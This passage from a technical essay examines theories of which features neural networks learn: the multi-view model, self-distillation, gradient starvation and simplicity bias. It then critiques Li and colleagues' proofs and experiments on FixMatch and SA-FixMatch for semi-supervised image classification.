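Allen-Zhu and Li trained the CIFAR networks with CutOut, which masks squares in the labelled images, but the networks still seem to have missed features that an ensemble could supply. This complicates the account of strong augmentation, because masking evidently doesn't guarantee that a network learns every feature.

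### Does repeated self-distillation add features?

The last row of the table is self-distillation, in which teacher and student have the same architecture. Allen-Zhu and Li explain its gain as that of an ensemble of two networks. The student learns one feature for each class on its own and also learns the teacher's. These are the same feature half the time, so the student learns three quarters of all features on average, compared with half for a single network. The theorem therefore bounds the student's error by 0.26μ.

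In *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) tested repeated self-distillation, in which each student becomes the teacher of the next. If each new student learns an independent random half of the features in addition to those its teacher passes on, the share learned should rise from a half to three quarters, seven eighths and fifteen sixteenths. They ran three rounds on CIFAR-10 with two architectures, with and without heavy augmentation, and with three different weightings of the true labels against the teacher's output. The first round improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 settings, and the second lowered it in 9. In a typical case without augmentation, accuracy went from 95.57% to 95.84%, then to 95.60% and 95.59%.

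These differences are small, with standard deviations of around 0.1 points over three runs, but random variation alone is unlikely to hide a steady improvement in so many settings. Allen-Zhu and Li had also noted that repeating self-distillation brought very little improvement. Their theorem covers a single round, in which the student first trains on labels and then copies the teacher, whereas Pham and colleagues' students did both at once. A student that quickly learns its teacher's features has little gradient left to learn its own random set of features, so Allen-Zhu and Li's model might be consistent with this result, but nobody has proved that it is.

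Pham and colleagues also point out that ensembles always outperformed the students distilled from them. This objection is weaker because the students improved as the ensemble grew from two networks to nine, and the theorem guarantees near-perfect transfer only in the limit of many classes.

Their own explanation is that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, settings of the weights where small changes barely raise the loss. On CIFAR-10, students ended up in flatter minima than their teachers by two standard measures of curvature. But flatness tracked accuracy poorly in the same experiments. Students were flatter than networks trained with a method that seeks flat minima, yet without heavy augmentation those networks were more accurate than the students, at 96.25%. On house numbers, the most accurate student was slightly sharper than its teacher, and a much flatter student in the next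 round was less accurate. Self-distillation may be a poor test of the multi-view model because too many things change at once.

### Strong features and simple features

The same vanishing gradient can arise when frequency, rather than the lottery, determines which feature the network learns first. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a case in which every example of a class contains one feature and only some also contain another. Both features identify the class perfectly, but the network learns the rarer one more slowly and is not confident about an example that contains it alone.

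Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned this into a theorem about strength. They study a linearised network with two classes, trained with cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights. A feature is a direction in the space of the network's gradients, and its strength s measures how much of the training data's variation lies along that direction. Let z₂* be the trained network's response to feature 2. If feature 1 is stronger and the two overlap slightly across the training examples, then

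dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

so making the strong feature stronger lowers the response to the weak one. The weak feature doesn't vanish altogether, as it practically does in the multi-view theorem. There is also no lottery, because with the penalty on weights this problem has a single best solution, which does not depend on where training starts.

In one experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained an ordinary network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When the crescents overlapped slightly in the horizontal direction, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimizer all failed to restore the curved boundary.

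Another experiment trained networks to tell coloured digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Since a quarter of the labels were wrong, a network using shape alone could reach at most 75% accuracy. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points over ten runs. A network that relied on shape would have scored around 73%, so the networks must have relied mainly on colour in all ten runs.

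To check whether starvation was the cause, Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the penalty on weights with a penalty on the squared output scores, which prevents the network from becoming very confident. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%. Tests on blank coloured images showed that the network still responded to colour, but it had also learned shape. This is good evidence that overconfidence in colour had been hindering the learning of shape, although they chose the size of the penalty using the test conditions. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the same penalty raised accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.9%. Either it taught the network few new features there, or the missing features had little effect on accuracy for typical photographs.

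Simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to learn simpler functions first, is a third explanation for which feature a network learns. Shah and colleagues found this bias to be extreme in neural networks. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate it with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network could fit the book by learning chess, but it will learn to follow the arrows instead. The multi-view model can't represent this difference in simplicity, because each of its features is a single vector and all are equally easy to learn. The coloured digits don't separate the effect of simplicity from that of predictive strength either, because colour was both simpler than shape and a better predictor in training.

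These accounts disagree about the effect of changing the random seed. If frequency, strength or simplicity determines which feature is learned, ten networks trained with different seeds should all learn the same feature and miss the same one, and averaging their outputs should improve accuracy little. Averaging improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 by almost five points, so chance must determine at least some of the features learned there. The multi-view formula allows for both outcomes, because the seed stops mattering when the difference in strength is large enough. A wheel and a headlight may be close enough in strength for chance to matter, but colour and digit shape were not. Such a large difference is a concern when the learned feature is a shortcut, which predicts the label only under the training conditions.

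## How does removing a learned feature make the network learn another?

A network trained only on labelled photographs does not learn to recognise the headlight, because almost every photograph that shows a headlight also shows a wheel, and the wheel is enough for a confident prediction. FixMatch can hide the wheel in an unlabelled photograph and still train the network to predict the label it gave the intact copy. The network then has to rely on what is still visible, including the headlight. Li and colleagues prove that this works for the small network and patch-based images that Allen-Zhu and Li used, with the addition of many unlabelled images and a simple model of strong augmentation.

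### A model of strong augmentation

Two random switches, ε₁ and ε₂, control the model. Each is either 0 or 1. ε₁ is 0 with probability π₁, and ε₂ is 0 with probability π₂. For a car with a wheel and a headlight, strong augmentation multiplies each patch by a factor that depends on its content:

- max(ε₁, ε₂) for patches with the wheel
- max(1 − ε₁, ε₂) for patches with the headlight
- 1 − ε₂ for all other patches

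A factor of 0 blanks the patch and a factor of 1 leaves it alone, so there are three possible outcomes:

| ε₂ | ε₁ | Probability | What the strong view shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | π₁π₂ | Headlight and background |
| 0 | 1 | (1 − π₁)π₂ | Wheel and background |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 − π₂ | Wheel and headlight, no background |

So π₂ is the probability that the car loses a feature, and π₁ determines which one. If π₁ is 0.5 and π₂ is 0.2, then 10% of cars lose the wheel, 10% lose the headlight, and none lose both. A single-view image loses its only feature with probability π₂. Weak augmentation leaves images unchanged.

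The last row of the table describes a picture with all the clutter removed. Such a picture is easier to classify than the original, and strong augmentation hardly ever produces one in practice. This case doesn't affect the argument much, because the network is already confident about such pictures and they barely change its weights.

### The theorems

Li and colleagues track what the network has learned with the sum of positive alignments described earlier. For feature l of class i, this score is

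Φᵢ,ₗ = Σᵣ max(0, ⟨wᵢ,ᵣ, vᵢ,ₗ⟩)

Here vᵢ,ₗ is the feature and the sum runs over the filters wᵢ,ᵣ of class i. In this network the features simply add up, so the class score of an image X is approximately

Fᵢ(X) ≈ Φᵢ,₁Z₁(X) + Φᵢ,₂Z₂(X)

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the strengths of the two features in the image. If the wheel has a Φ of 7, a wheel of strength 1 adds about 7 to the car score, with or without a headlight.

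If there are ten classes and the other nine scores are zero, a car score of F gives a probability of exp(F)/(exp(F) + 9). The probability is 0.5 at a score of 2.2, 0.95 at 5.1 and 0.99 at 6.8. With k classes, the score needed for a confident prediction grows like log k. The theorems therefore treat a feature as learned if its Φ is at least a constant times log k, written Ω(log k). An unlearned feature has a Φ of at most one divided by a power of log k, written 1/polylog(k).

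Theorem 5 describes training in two phases. It assumes many classes, small gradient steps, a confidence threshold close to 1 and far more unlabelled than labelled images. At the end of Phase I, every class i has one feature l for which

Φᵢ,ₗ ≥ Ω(log k) and Φᵢ,₃₋ₗ ≤ 1/polylog(k)

The subscript 3 − l just means the other feature. At the end of Phase II,

Φᵢ,ₗ ≥ Ω(log k) for every class i and for both l = 1 and l = 2

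The network has learned one feature of each class by the end of Phase I and both by the end of Phase II. With labels alone, it doesn't learn the second feature however long it trains.

According to Corollary 6, a network that has learned only feature l of class i assigns images containing vᵢ,ₗ to class i and systematically misclassifies images that contain only vᵢ,₃₋ₗ. Suppose an image of a car shows only the headlight, which the network has not learned, so the car score is close to zero. If the background has a faint trace of a cat's ear with strength 0.05, and the ear has a Φ of 7, the cat score is about 0.35. This low score is enough for the network to predict "cat", provided any leftover trace of the wheel is even fainter.

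Theorem 4 gives the final result. After FixMatch training, with very high probability,

F_y(X) ≥ F_j(X) + Ω(log k) for every wrong class j

where y is the true class. This holds for all training images and for a new test image of either kind. The correct class wins by a clear margin, so the error is essentially zero, whereas a network trained on labels alone still misclassifies about half of the single-view images.

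The theorem shows that FixMatch does better, but it doesn't explain the size of the gain. If a fraction μ of test images are single-view, the improvement is only μ/2, and the theory requires μ to be small. FixMatch's gain on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels was about 35 percentage points. A gain that large would require about 70% of test images to be single-view, and with that many single-view images, labels alone could probably teach the network both features.

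### Phase I: one feature per class

At the start, no prediction on an unlabelled image reaches the threshold, so only the labelled images change the weights. Training proceeds as in Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, and for each class the network learns whichever feature wins the lottery. Suppose it learns the wheel for cars.

At the end of this phase, the network confidently recognises unlabelled cars that show both features or only the wheel. Cars that show only a headlight could teach it to recognise headlights, but it gives them a low probability, so FixMatch discards them. FixMatch therefore has to create headlight-only images from photographs that show both features. Strong augmentation can remove the wheel from one view, while the weakly augmented view keeps it and so lets the network assign the correct label.

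### Phase II: the same label with less of the car

An unlabelled image of a car might show both a wheel and a headlight. In the weak view, the network uses the wheel to give "car" a probability of 0.99, so "car" becomes the pseudo-label. Strong augmentation removes the wheel from the other view. The headlight still adds almost nothing to the car score, so with ten classes the probability of "car" in that view is about 0.1. The loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.30, and the upward push on the car score is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

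The push reaches the car filters through the patches, as in supervised training, but the patches now come from the strong view. The blanked wheel patches are all zeros and contribute nothing, so the filters' alignment with the wheel barely changes. The headlight patches remain, so every such car pushes the filters towards the headlight.

Suppose strong augmentation removes the learned feature from 10% of 100,000 unlabelled multi-view images in ten classes. The network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 when the learned feature is present and 0.1 when it is missing.

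| Strong views | Number | Loss per image | Total loss | Total push on the correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned feature present | 90,000 | 0.01 | 905 | 900 |
| Learned feature removed | 10,000 | 2.30 | 23,026 | 9,000 |

The masked tenth accounts for about 96% of the loss and 91% of the gradient on the correct output. In the earlier example with 1,000 labelled cars, the average push towards the headlight fell to 0.013 once the network had learned the wheel. Here, with π₁ = 0.5 and π₂ = 0.2, it is about 0.098, nearly eight times as large.

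The masked images' share of the loss falls as the network learns from them. It is 88% when the network gives them a probability of 0.5, 54% at 0.9, and 10% at 0.99, which is also their share of the images.

If strong augmentation removes the learned feature from only one image in a thousand, the masked images start with 19% of the loss. But training on the intact images doesn't counteract training on the masked ones, and the intact images' loss keeps shrinking. When the probability on intact images reaches 0.9999, the masked images again account for 96% of the loss. Rare removal therefore mainly delays learning, unless the network memorises the masked images first.

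Even without competition from the wheel, the headlight has a slow start. While its score is still small, each step of size η changes it roughly as follows:

Φ ← Φ + (η/k) · φ′(Φ)

The factor 1/k appears because only one image in k belongs to the class. The slope φ′ is tiny for weak responses, as it was for the wheel at the beginning of Phase I. Li and colleagues derive this rule for SA-FixMatch, a variant of FixMatch that always masks the learned feature. In this variant, the headlight needs about k²/η steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, to reach a moderate score. After that, the slope is close to 1 and learning speeds up. Random masking makes the growth slower than in SA-FixMatch, because it hides the wheel in only some images at each step.

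The proof must also establish that no new feature's Φ is too small relative to the others. Suppose the cat's eye reached a Φ of 10 while the headlight stopped at 3. A stray trace of an eye can have a strength of up to 0.4, which would add 4 to the cat score, more than the 3 that a headlight of strength 1 adds to the car score. Such photographs would keep producing a large loss, so gradient descent can't converge there. Li and colleagues show that once the average error on the masked multi-view images falls below about 1/k⁴, every feature's Φ is large enough to outweigh the stray traces.

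### Starting Phase II earlier

With ten classes, FixMatch uses an unlabelled image of a car only when its car score reaches 5.1, a probability of 0.95. The network often ranks the right class first well before that. At a score of 2, "car" has a probability of 0.45 and each of the other nine classes has 0.06.

FreeMatch and SoftMatch can use this photograph because their thresholds depend on the network's current confidence. In Li and colleagues' analysis, such thresholds let Phase II start at T₀, when the winning features have reached a moderate score, instead of much later at T₁, when Phase I ends. From T₀ onwards, the wheel's score keeps rising while the network also learns the headlight from images of cars without wheels. The network learns both features by the end of training in either case, so the theory predicts that adaptive thresholds give faster training but not a better final network.

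The proof probably overstates the time saved, because its Phase I continues until the loss on the labelled images is almost zero. A real network can reach 0.95 confidence on many unlabelled images long before that.

The proof also uses a more cautious threshold than FreeMatch. It uses no unlabelled images before T₀, and the threshold then follows the highest confidence on any multi-view image. FreeMatch uses unlabelled images from the beginning, and its threshold follows the average confidence. Wang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two bell-shaped classes on a line and a classifier whose confidence grows with a parameter β. If the class means are two standard deviations apart and β is 1, a threshold of 0.95 admits only 2.6% of the inputs, nearly all with correct pseudo-labels. A threshold of 0.6 admits 80%, but 10% of those have the wrong pseudo-label. The proof avoids the wrong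 pseudo-labels that come with starting early by admitting only the most confident images.

The theory predicts no head start for FlexMatch. FlexMatch's thresholds differ between classes only if some classes are harder than others, and in the model the network learns all classes at about the same rate. Li and colleagues therefore set every class's threshold to the fixed one, which turns FlexMatch into FixMatch. But Zhang and colleagues report that FlexMatch reaches FixMatch's final accuracy in less than a fifth of the training time. That speed-up must come from something the model leaves out, such as differences between classes or the low thresholds that FlexMatch uses early in training.

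The analysis of Dash has a more serious problem, which is that the proof covers only a modified version of the method. Li and colleagues apply Dash's loss limit to the weak view, which turns it into an ordinary confidence threshold. The original method applies the limit to the strong view, where a low limit discards the images that drive Phase II.

### Pseudo-labels from an unchanged image

The proof assumes that weak augmentation leaves an image unchanged, which barely weakens this part of the proof. If weak augmentation sometimes cropped out the wheel, the network would have no confident pseudo-label for that view, so FixMatch would skip the image for one step and could use it again later. When Li and colleagues removed weak augmentation from FixMatch, accuracy fell by less than one point, but they had at least 1,000 labels. With 250 labels, Sohn and colleagues found that a network trained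 without weak augmentation overfitted to its pseudo-labels. The theory does not model this overfitting.

The assumption also rules out another way of learning features. In *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) give the example of a collection of images in which most cows face right. A network may learn to recognise right-facing cows and memorise the few that face left. A horizontal flip makes both directions equally common, so the network can learn both without losing any feature. They prove a similar result for a two-layer network trained on images that each contain one of several features. Without augmentation, the network learns the common features and memorises the images with rare ones, but it learns every feature if augmentation turns each one into all the others.

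Masking could not make a network learn a new feature from Shen and colleagues' images, because each image has only one feature, and removing it would leave nothing to learn from. Phase II depends on many images that show a learned and an unlearned feature together, so that the network can use the learned feature to label the image while it learns the other. Suppose a network has learned to recognize cars by their wheels but not their headlights. If no photograph showed both, FixMatch would discard the headlight photographs, and masking the wheels in the other photographs would not reveal a headlight.

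### One whole feature at a time

If the square covers both the wheel and the headlight, the pseudo-label is still "car", but only the road and the sky remain. The step that isolates the unlearned feature then fails, and the gradient pushes the filters towards the background or noise specific to that photograph.

Li and colleagues justify their assumption by pointing out that different features usually lie in different places. This is reasonable for CutOut. If a wheel and a headlight are each six pixels across and lie side by side, four pixels apart, a 16-pixel square hides both at 11 of its 1,024 possible centres, or about 1%, and hides the wheel at about 12%. But FixMatch combines CutOut with RandAugment, which can darken the whole picture, so both features can be lost in other ways.

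The proof could probably tolerate a few images that lose both features, since it already allows for rare single-view images that lose their only feature. Images that lose both matter more later in training, because the network can reduce their loss only by memorising them or relying on the background. If 1,000 of the 100,000 images lose both features and the network assigns a probability of 0.99 to the correct class for all the others, those 1,000 would account for about 70% of the remaining loss.

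Partial removal causes a different problem, because a very confident network can learn little from a half-covered wheel. With a Φ of 6.8, a wheel at 40% strength still gives "car" a probability of about 0.63, so the push drops from 0.9 to 0.37. With a Φ of 15, the probability is 0.98 and almost no push remains. In a related proof for labelled images in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) assume that augmentation only weakens a feature.

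### Equal features and no shortcuts

In the model, both features of a class have similar strengths. A headlight at half strength would still receive a push in Phase II, but a much smaller one. If the power q in φ is 4, its initial growth would be 16 times slower. The headlight would no longer be guaranteed to become strong before training ends.

CutOut also hides large features less often. A 16-pixel square completely covers a feature 12 pixels across at only 25 of its 1,024 possible centres, or 2.4%, compared with 12% for a feature six pixels across. The features that most need hiding may therefore be the hardest to hide, since the network tends to learn the stronger feature first, and a feature may be strong because it fills more of the picture.

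The model also contains no shortcuts, because stray features from other classes appear at random and don't help to predict the label. Grass in photographs of cows does help. If a square hides the cow's head, the grass remains beside the pseudo-label "cow", and training strengthens the network's response to the grass and the legs in a similar way. Phase II would still teach the network an additional predictive feature, but this would no longer guarantee better test accuracy, since a network that has learned grass may misclassify a cow on a beach.

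### Correct pseudo-labels

In Phase II, the network learns to associate the headlight with the pseudo-label's class. Occasional random errors in the pseudo-labels don't prevent it from learning the correct association. Suppose strong augmentation removes the wheels from 100 car images, the network gives every class a probability of 0.1, and five of the images have the wrong pseudo-label "truck". The 95 correct pseudo-labels push the car score up by 0.9 each, and the five wrong ones push it down by 0.1 each. The net push is +85 on the car score and −5 on the truck score, so the network still learns the headlight as a feature of cars.

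Systematic errors are worse. If the network labels every pickup as a truck, training teaches it to associate the pickups' visible features with "truck", and no correctly labelled pickups counteract this. The theory rules this out because, by the end of Phase I, the network correctly classifies nearly every multi-view image. Guaranteeing that requires the number of labelled images to grow as a power of the number of classes, so labels are scarce in the theory only compared with the unlabelled images.

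FixMatch often starts from a much weaker network. In Sohn and colleagues' runs with ten atypical labelled images, for example, Phase II never began. Li and colleagues' proof also requires a threshold close to 1, so it doesn't guarantee correct pseudo-labels at the 0.7 threshold they used in their own ImageNet experiments.

### Enough unlabelled images

The network can also fit an image of a car whose wheel has been removed by memorising the photograph's noise, as it does with rare single-view images in supervised training. Whether it memorises the noise depends on the number of such images. If there are 1,000, all of them train the network to detect the headlight, but only one trains it to memorise any particular photograph's noise. With ten, the headlight's advantage is much smaller, and the network may memorise the noise before it learns the headlight.

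The proof avoids this by assuming a very large number of unlabelled images. Even if strong augmentation always removed the learned feature, the proof would need at least k⁵ unlabelled images for k classes, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. This is 100,000 images for ten classes and ten billion for 100 classes, while CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images. The proof needs even more for FixMatch, which removes the learned feature only some of the time. These numbers are sufficient for the proof, and training may require far fewer images.

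The requirement grows as removal becomes rarer, and Li and colleagues assume that removal is very rare. They estimate π₂ as (C/P)^C, where C is the number of patches that contain a feature and P is the number of patches in the image. With ten classes, P is 100, and for C = 2 the estimate is 0.0004. Of 100,000 images, only about 20 would lose their learned feature at any one time. This estimate seems too low, because a mask that covers a random quarter of the patches would hide both patches of a feature about 6% of the time, and the square in the earlier example hides a small wheel 12% of the time. A larger π₂ would reduce the requirement, but it would also weaken Li and colleagues' argument that strong augmentation changes little on labelled images, which relies on π₂ being small.

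The paper has a smaller inconsistency in how it counts masked images. Suppose π₁ is 0.8 and π₂ is 0.2, so that feature 1 is removed from 16% of images and feature 2 from 4%. Classes that learned feature 2 first determine how much unlabelled data FixMatch needs, because that feature is removed from only 4% of their images. The proof therefore divides by the smaller probability, but the main text uses the larger one when it compares FixMatch with SA-FixMatch. Li and colleagues use equal probabilities in their slides for a talk on the paper, so the difference disappears there.

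This count also leaves out an advantage of actual training. FixMatch draws new strong views on every pass, so nearly every car with a small wheel will be shown without it at some point.

### A shallow network

The network in the theory applies each filter to one patch at a time and adds up the responses, so blanking the wheel removes its contribution and leaves the headlight's unchanged. A masked multi-view image is therefore equivalent to a single-view one, and in the proof, what the network learns from masked images also applies to real photographs that show only a headlight.

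A deep network combines information from different parts of the image. It might respond to a headlight only when a wheel is nearby, so removing the wheel would also change its response to the headlight. It might also treat the edge of the grey square as an object. The large loss would still push the network to change, but the proof would no longer show that it learns the headlight, or that what it learns from masked cars works for unmasked cars.

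The proof also assumes that every step uses the gradient over the whole dataset and that the pseudo-labels stay correct, so the total loss never rises. FixMatch uses small random batches, and its pseudo-labels can change during training. Its loss can therefore rise, and a network that has started to learn the headlight is not guaranteed to keep it.

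## Do experiments on FixMatch support this explanation?

The proof covers a small network and idealised images, so experiments are needed to test whether real networks behave the same way. Li and colleagues first checked whether strong augmentation removes features. They trained networks on labelled photographs, using only flips and small shifts as augmentation, then applied one strong operation at a time to the test images. The photographs came from CIFAR-100 and STL-10, a ten-class collection of larger images (96 by 96 pixels).

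| Change to the test images | CIFAR-100 accuracy | STL-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.95% | 86.44% |
| CutOut | 38.67% | 62.94% |
| Solarisation | 52.70% | 78.94% |
| Equalisation | 60.14% | 80.74% |
| Rotation | 67.97% | 82.29% |
| Colour change | 69.71% | 84.34% |
| Sharpness change | 72.99% | 82.17% |
| Fewer colour levels | 76.17% | 86.19% |
| Horizontal shear | 78.38% | 85.01% |
| Horizontal shift | 80.69% | 84.44% |

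CutOut did the most damage on both datasets, followed by solarisation. After looking at the altered pictures, Li and colleagues concluded that the most damaging operations are the ones that can remove features. CutOut and solarisation can erase part of an object, while equalisation, which evens out the range of brightness, tends to remove colour but keep shape.

Accuracy can also fall because a picture looks unfamiliar. These networks were trained on shifted images, but not on images with a blank square or a rotation. Rotation hides little apart from the corners, yet it lowered accuracy by 13 points on CIFAR-100. Placing the same square on the background instead of the object would have helped to separate the two effects, because both pictures would be unfamiliar but only one would lose a feature.

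The drop in accuracy under CutOut is also too large for the theory's model of strong augmentation. On CIFAR-100, CutOut's square made the network misclassify at least 52% of the images it had classified correctly without it. In the model, a network that has learned one feature per class fails only when that feature disappears. If a class's two features are equally likely to disappear, this happens in at most half of the images, even if every strong view loses a feature. So real squares must often remove several features at once or confuse the network in some other way, and they do so far more often than the proof assumes.

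Damage alone doesn't make an operation useful for training. Adversarial perturbations are designed to do as much damage as possible, but FixMatch trained badly with them in 2020. CutOut is both damaging and useful. Removing it from FixMatch's strong views lowers accuracy sharply, and *Semi-supervised semantic segmentation needs strong, varied perturbations* (2019) also credits it with most of UDA's gain.

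### Masking the region the network relies on

If FixMatch works because it sometimes removes a learned feature, removing that feature more reliably should work better. Li and colleagues tested this with SA-FixMatch (Semantic-Aware FixMatch). It replaces CutOut, which places its square at random, with SA-CutOut, which picks the position as follows.

1. Check that the network has a confident pseudo-label for the unlabelled image.
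2. Use Grad-CAM to find the regions that contributed to that prediction.
3. In each region, find the point with the highest Grad-CAM score and average the scores in a square around it, for example 16 by 16 pixels.
4. Mask the region with the highest average.

If the network recognises a car by its wheel, the square should cover the wheel and leave the headlight visible. For a 32 by 32 image, the last convolutional layer of the network used for CIFAR-100 has an 8 by 8 grid, so Grad-CAM can locate a feature only to within about four pixels, and the square can be placed only approximately.

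SA-CutOut is useful only after the network has learned something to mask, so Li and colleagues used it in the last 32 of 150 epochs. Adding it made training take about 15% longer. They kept the rest of the method the same, including RandAugment.

Their Theorem 13 states that SA-FixMatch reaches the same near-perfect accuracy as FixMatch with fewer unlabelled images. If N is the number that the proof requires for FixMatch, SA-FixMatch needs

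N_SA = max(π₁π₂, (1 − π₁)π₂) · N

where π₂ is the probability that a strong view loses a feature and π₁ determines which one. With π₁ = 0.5 and π₂ = 0.2, random masking removes the learned feature from a tenth of the images, while SA-CutOut removes it from all of them. SA-FixMatch then needs a tenth as many. The paper's own estimate of π₂ is far smaller, which would make the saving much larger.

The theorem compares the numbers of images that are sufficient for the proof. It doesn't predict how much accuracy FixMatch loses with fewer images, and with enough images both methods should perform equally well. The direct test would be to keep the labels fixed, vary the number of unlabelled images, and measure how many each method needs to reach a given accuracy. Li and colleagues instead compared the accuracy of the two methods on datasets of fixed size.

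### Larger gains on photographs of dogs

They ran each comparison three times, using the whole training set as unlabelled data. Imagewoof contains ten dog breeds from ImageNet. The table gives mean test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation for the two semi-supervised methods.

| Dataset | Labels | Supervised baseline | FixMatch | SA-FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 11.45 | 55.16 ± 0.63 | 55.57 ± 0.43 |
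| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 40.45 | 71.36 ± 0.44 | 72.12 ± 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 63.77 | 77.25 ± 0.22 | 77.46 ± 0.16 |
| STL-10 | 40 | 23.61 | 70.00 ± 4.02 | 71.81 ± 4.23 |
| STL-10 | 250 | 38.83 | 88.73 ± 0.92 | 89.45 ± 1.19 |
| STL-10 | 1,000 | 64.08 | 93.45 ± 0.19 | 94.04 ± 0.19 |
| Imagewoof | 250 | 25.94 | 43.00 ± 1.46 | 46.73 ± 1.36 |
| Imagewoof | 1,000 | 42.04 | 64.91 ± 1.18 | 67.76 ± 1.29 |
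| Imagewoof | 2,000 | 60.77 | 74.05 ± 0.15 | 75.62 ± 0.13 |
| ImageNet | 100,000 | 44.62 | 50.80 ± 0.73 | 52.18 ± 0.32 |

The improvements on Imagewoof and ImageNet are probably real, since each is well outside the spread of the runs. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels and STL-10 with 40, the difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either method and could easily be due to chance. Still, SA-FixMatch did better in all ten comparisons. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, that would happen about one time in a thousand.

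Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to object size. On CIFAR-100 and STL-10, the object fills most of the picture, so a random square usually covers part of it. On Imagewoof and ImageNet, the object usually fills less than a quarter of the picture, so a random square often lands on the background and SA-CutOut can help more.

That explanation works only if covering part of a feature is enough. In a 32-pixel image, a 16-pixel square touches a feature 12 pixels across at about 71% of the square's possible positions, and one 6 pixels across at about 43%. But the square is more likely to hide the smaller feature completely. If only complete removal counts, as the theory assumes, SA-CutOut should help most where the features are small, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

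The explanation is also harder to believe for Imagewoof, because each of its 9,025 training images was used thousands of times. Even a random square must have covered every small feature many times. It is more plausible that random masking had too few chances on ImageNet, where each image was used only about 30 times.

The square may also be too big to have the effect the theory describes. CutOut's square covers a quarter of the image on every dataset. If SA-CutOut uses a square of the same size on Imagewoof and centres it on a dog that fills less than a quarter of the picture, it could hide nearly the whole dog. The network would then have to match the pseudo-label from a paw, a tail or the carpet. Test accuracy wouldn't show whether the network had learned features of the dog or of the background, because the test photographs have the same kinds of background.

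### Smaller squares

The mask-size experiment is the most informative in the paper because the dataset stays the same. Li and colleagues trained both methods on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, using square masks of four sizes. The second column, which isn't from their paper, gives the chance that a randomly placed square completely hides a feature six pixels across and well away from the border.

| Width of square | Chance of hiding the feature | FixMatch | SA-FixMatch | Difference |
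|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 0% | 48.65% | 52.71% | 4.06 |
| 8 pixels | 0.9% | 50.11% | 52.95% | 2.84 |
| 12 pixels | 4.8% | 53.48% | 55.37% | 1.89 |
| 16 pixels | 11.8% | 55.23% | 55.78% | 0.55 |

Both methods improve as the square grows, and the advantage of aiming it shrinks steadily from 4.06 to 0.55 points. One would expect this if covering the learned feature matters and large random squares already cover it often enough. It also fits DeVries and Taylor's finding, on labelled images, that aiming a large mask was no better than placing it at random. Li and colleagues give no standard deviations here, but noise alone is unlikely to explain such a steady fall.

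The top row is a problem for the strict form of the theory. A four-pixel square can't cover a six-pixel feature wherever it is placed, yet choosing where to place the square helps most in this row. Either the features that matter on CIFAR-100 are tiny, or weakening a feature is enough to make the network learn new ones.

A rough calculation suggests that weakening a feature could be enough. Suppose one feature gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 among 100 classes, and the other 99 classes have a score of zero. A 4×4-pixel square covers 44% of a 6×6-pixel feature. If the feature's contribution to the score falls in proportion, the probability drops to 0.63 and the push on the correct class's score rises from 0.01 to 0.37. A randomly placed square would touch the feature only 8% of the time, but one aimed at the feature should hit it nearly every time. So a weaker version of the explanation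 could still hold, in which the network learns new features whenever strong augmentation makes an old one insufficient.

The same table limits how much of FixMatch's gain masking can explain. With a four-pixel square, which covers at most 1.6% of the image, FixMatch still reached 48.65%, while the supervised baseline reached 11.45% in the main experiment. Enlarging the square to 16 pixels added less than seven points. Most of the gain in this setting therefore doesn't depend on hiding large parts of the image with a square. RandAugment may remove features in other ways, such as by solarising the image, but this experiment doesn't measure that.

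It also lacks a control that separates the effect of covering the learned feature from the effect of covering the object rather than the background, since SA-CutOut does both. Masking a part of the object with a low Grad-CAM score would show which of these helps. If the theory is right, covering the unlearned headlight should help much less than covering the learned wheel.

### Training without any extra images

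In another experiment, Li and colleagues used the labelled images, with their labels removed, as FixMatch's only unlabelled data. They trained for 50 epochs instead of 150.

| Dataset | Images | Supervised baseline | FixMatch | SA-FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 40 | 19.93% | 38.88% | 40.25% |
| STL-10 | 250 | 44.06% | 64.70% | 65.85% |
| STL-10 | 1,000 | 67.29% | 79.15% | 79.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 9.87% | 18.58% | 19.72% |
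| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 40.98% | 47.20% | 47.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 63.48% | 67.94% | 68.30% |
| ImageNet | 100,000 | 41.82% | 43.34% | 44.88% |

When trained on 40 photographs with no extra images, FixMatch almost doubled the baseline's accuracy, so the information in extra images can't explain this gain. But extra images also matter. With the full unlabelled set, FixMatch's gain over its baseline was about two and a half times as large on STL-10 and three to five times as large on CIFAR-100, although training was also longer.

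The experiment is weaker evidence about pseudo-labels, because the network has already trained on the true labels of these images and its confident pseudo-labels will mostly repeat them. FixMatch is then close to supervised training with many additional strongly augmented views. Perhaps the supervised baseline could have matched FixMatch if it had trained on as many of these views with the true labels.

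Li and colleagues argue that their analysis of SA-FixMatch still applies when the labelled and unlabelled sets contain the same images, because SA-CutOut always removes the learned feature. But the proof relies on a large number of unlabelled images, and with four photographs per class a network could easily memorise what remains after masking. The experiment shows that the method works even with very few images, but the theorem doesn't cover that case, so the result is weak support for the proof.

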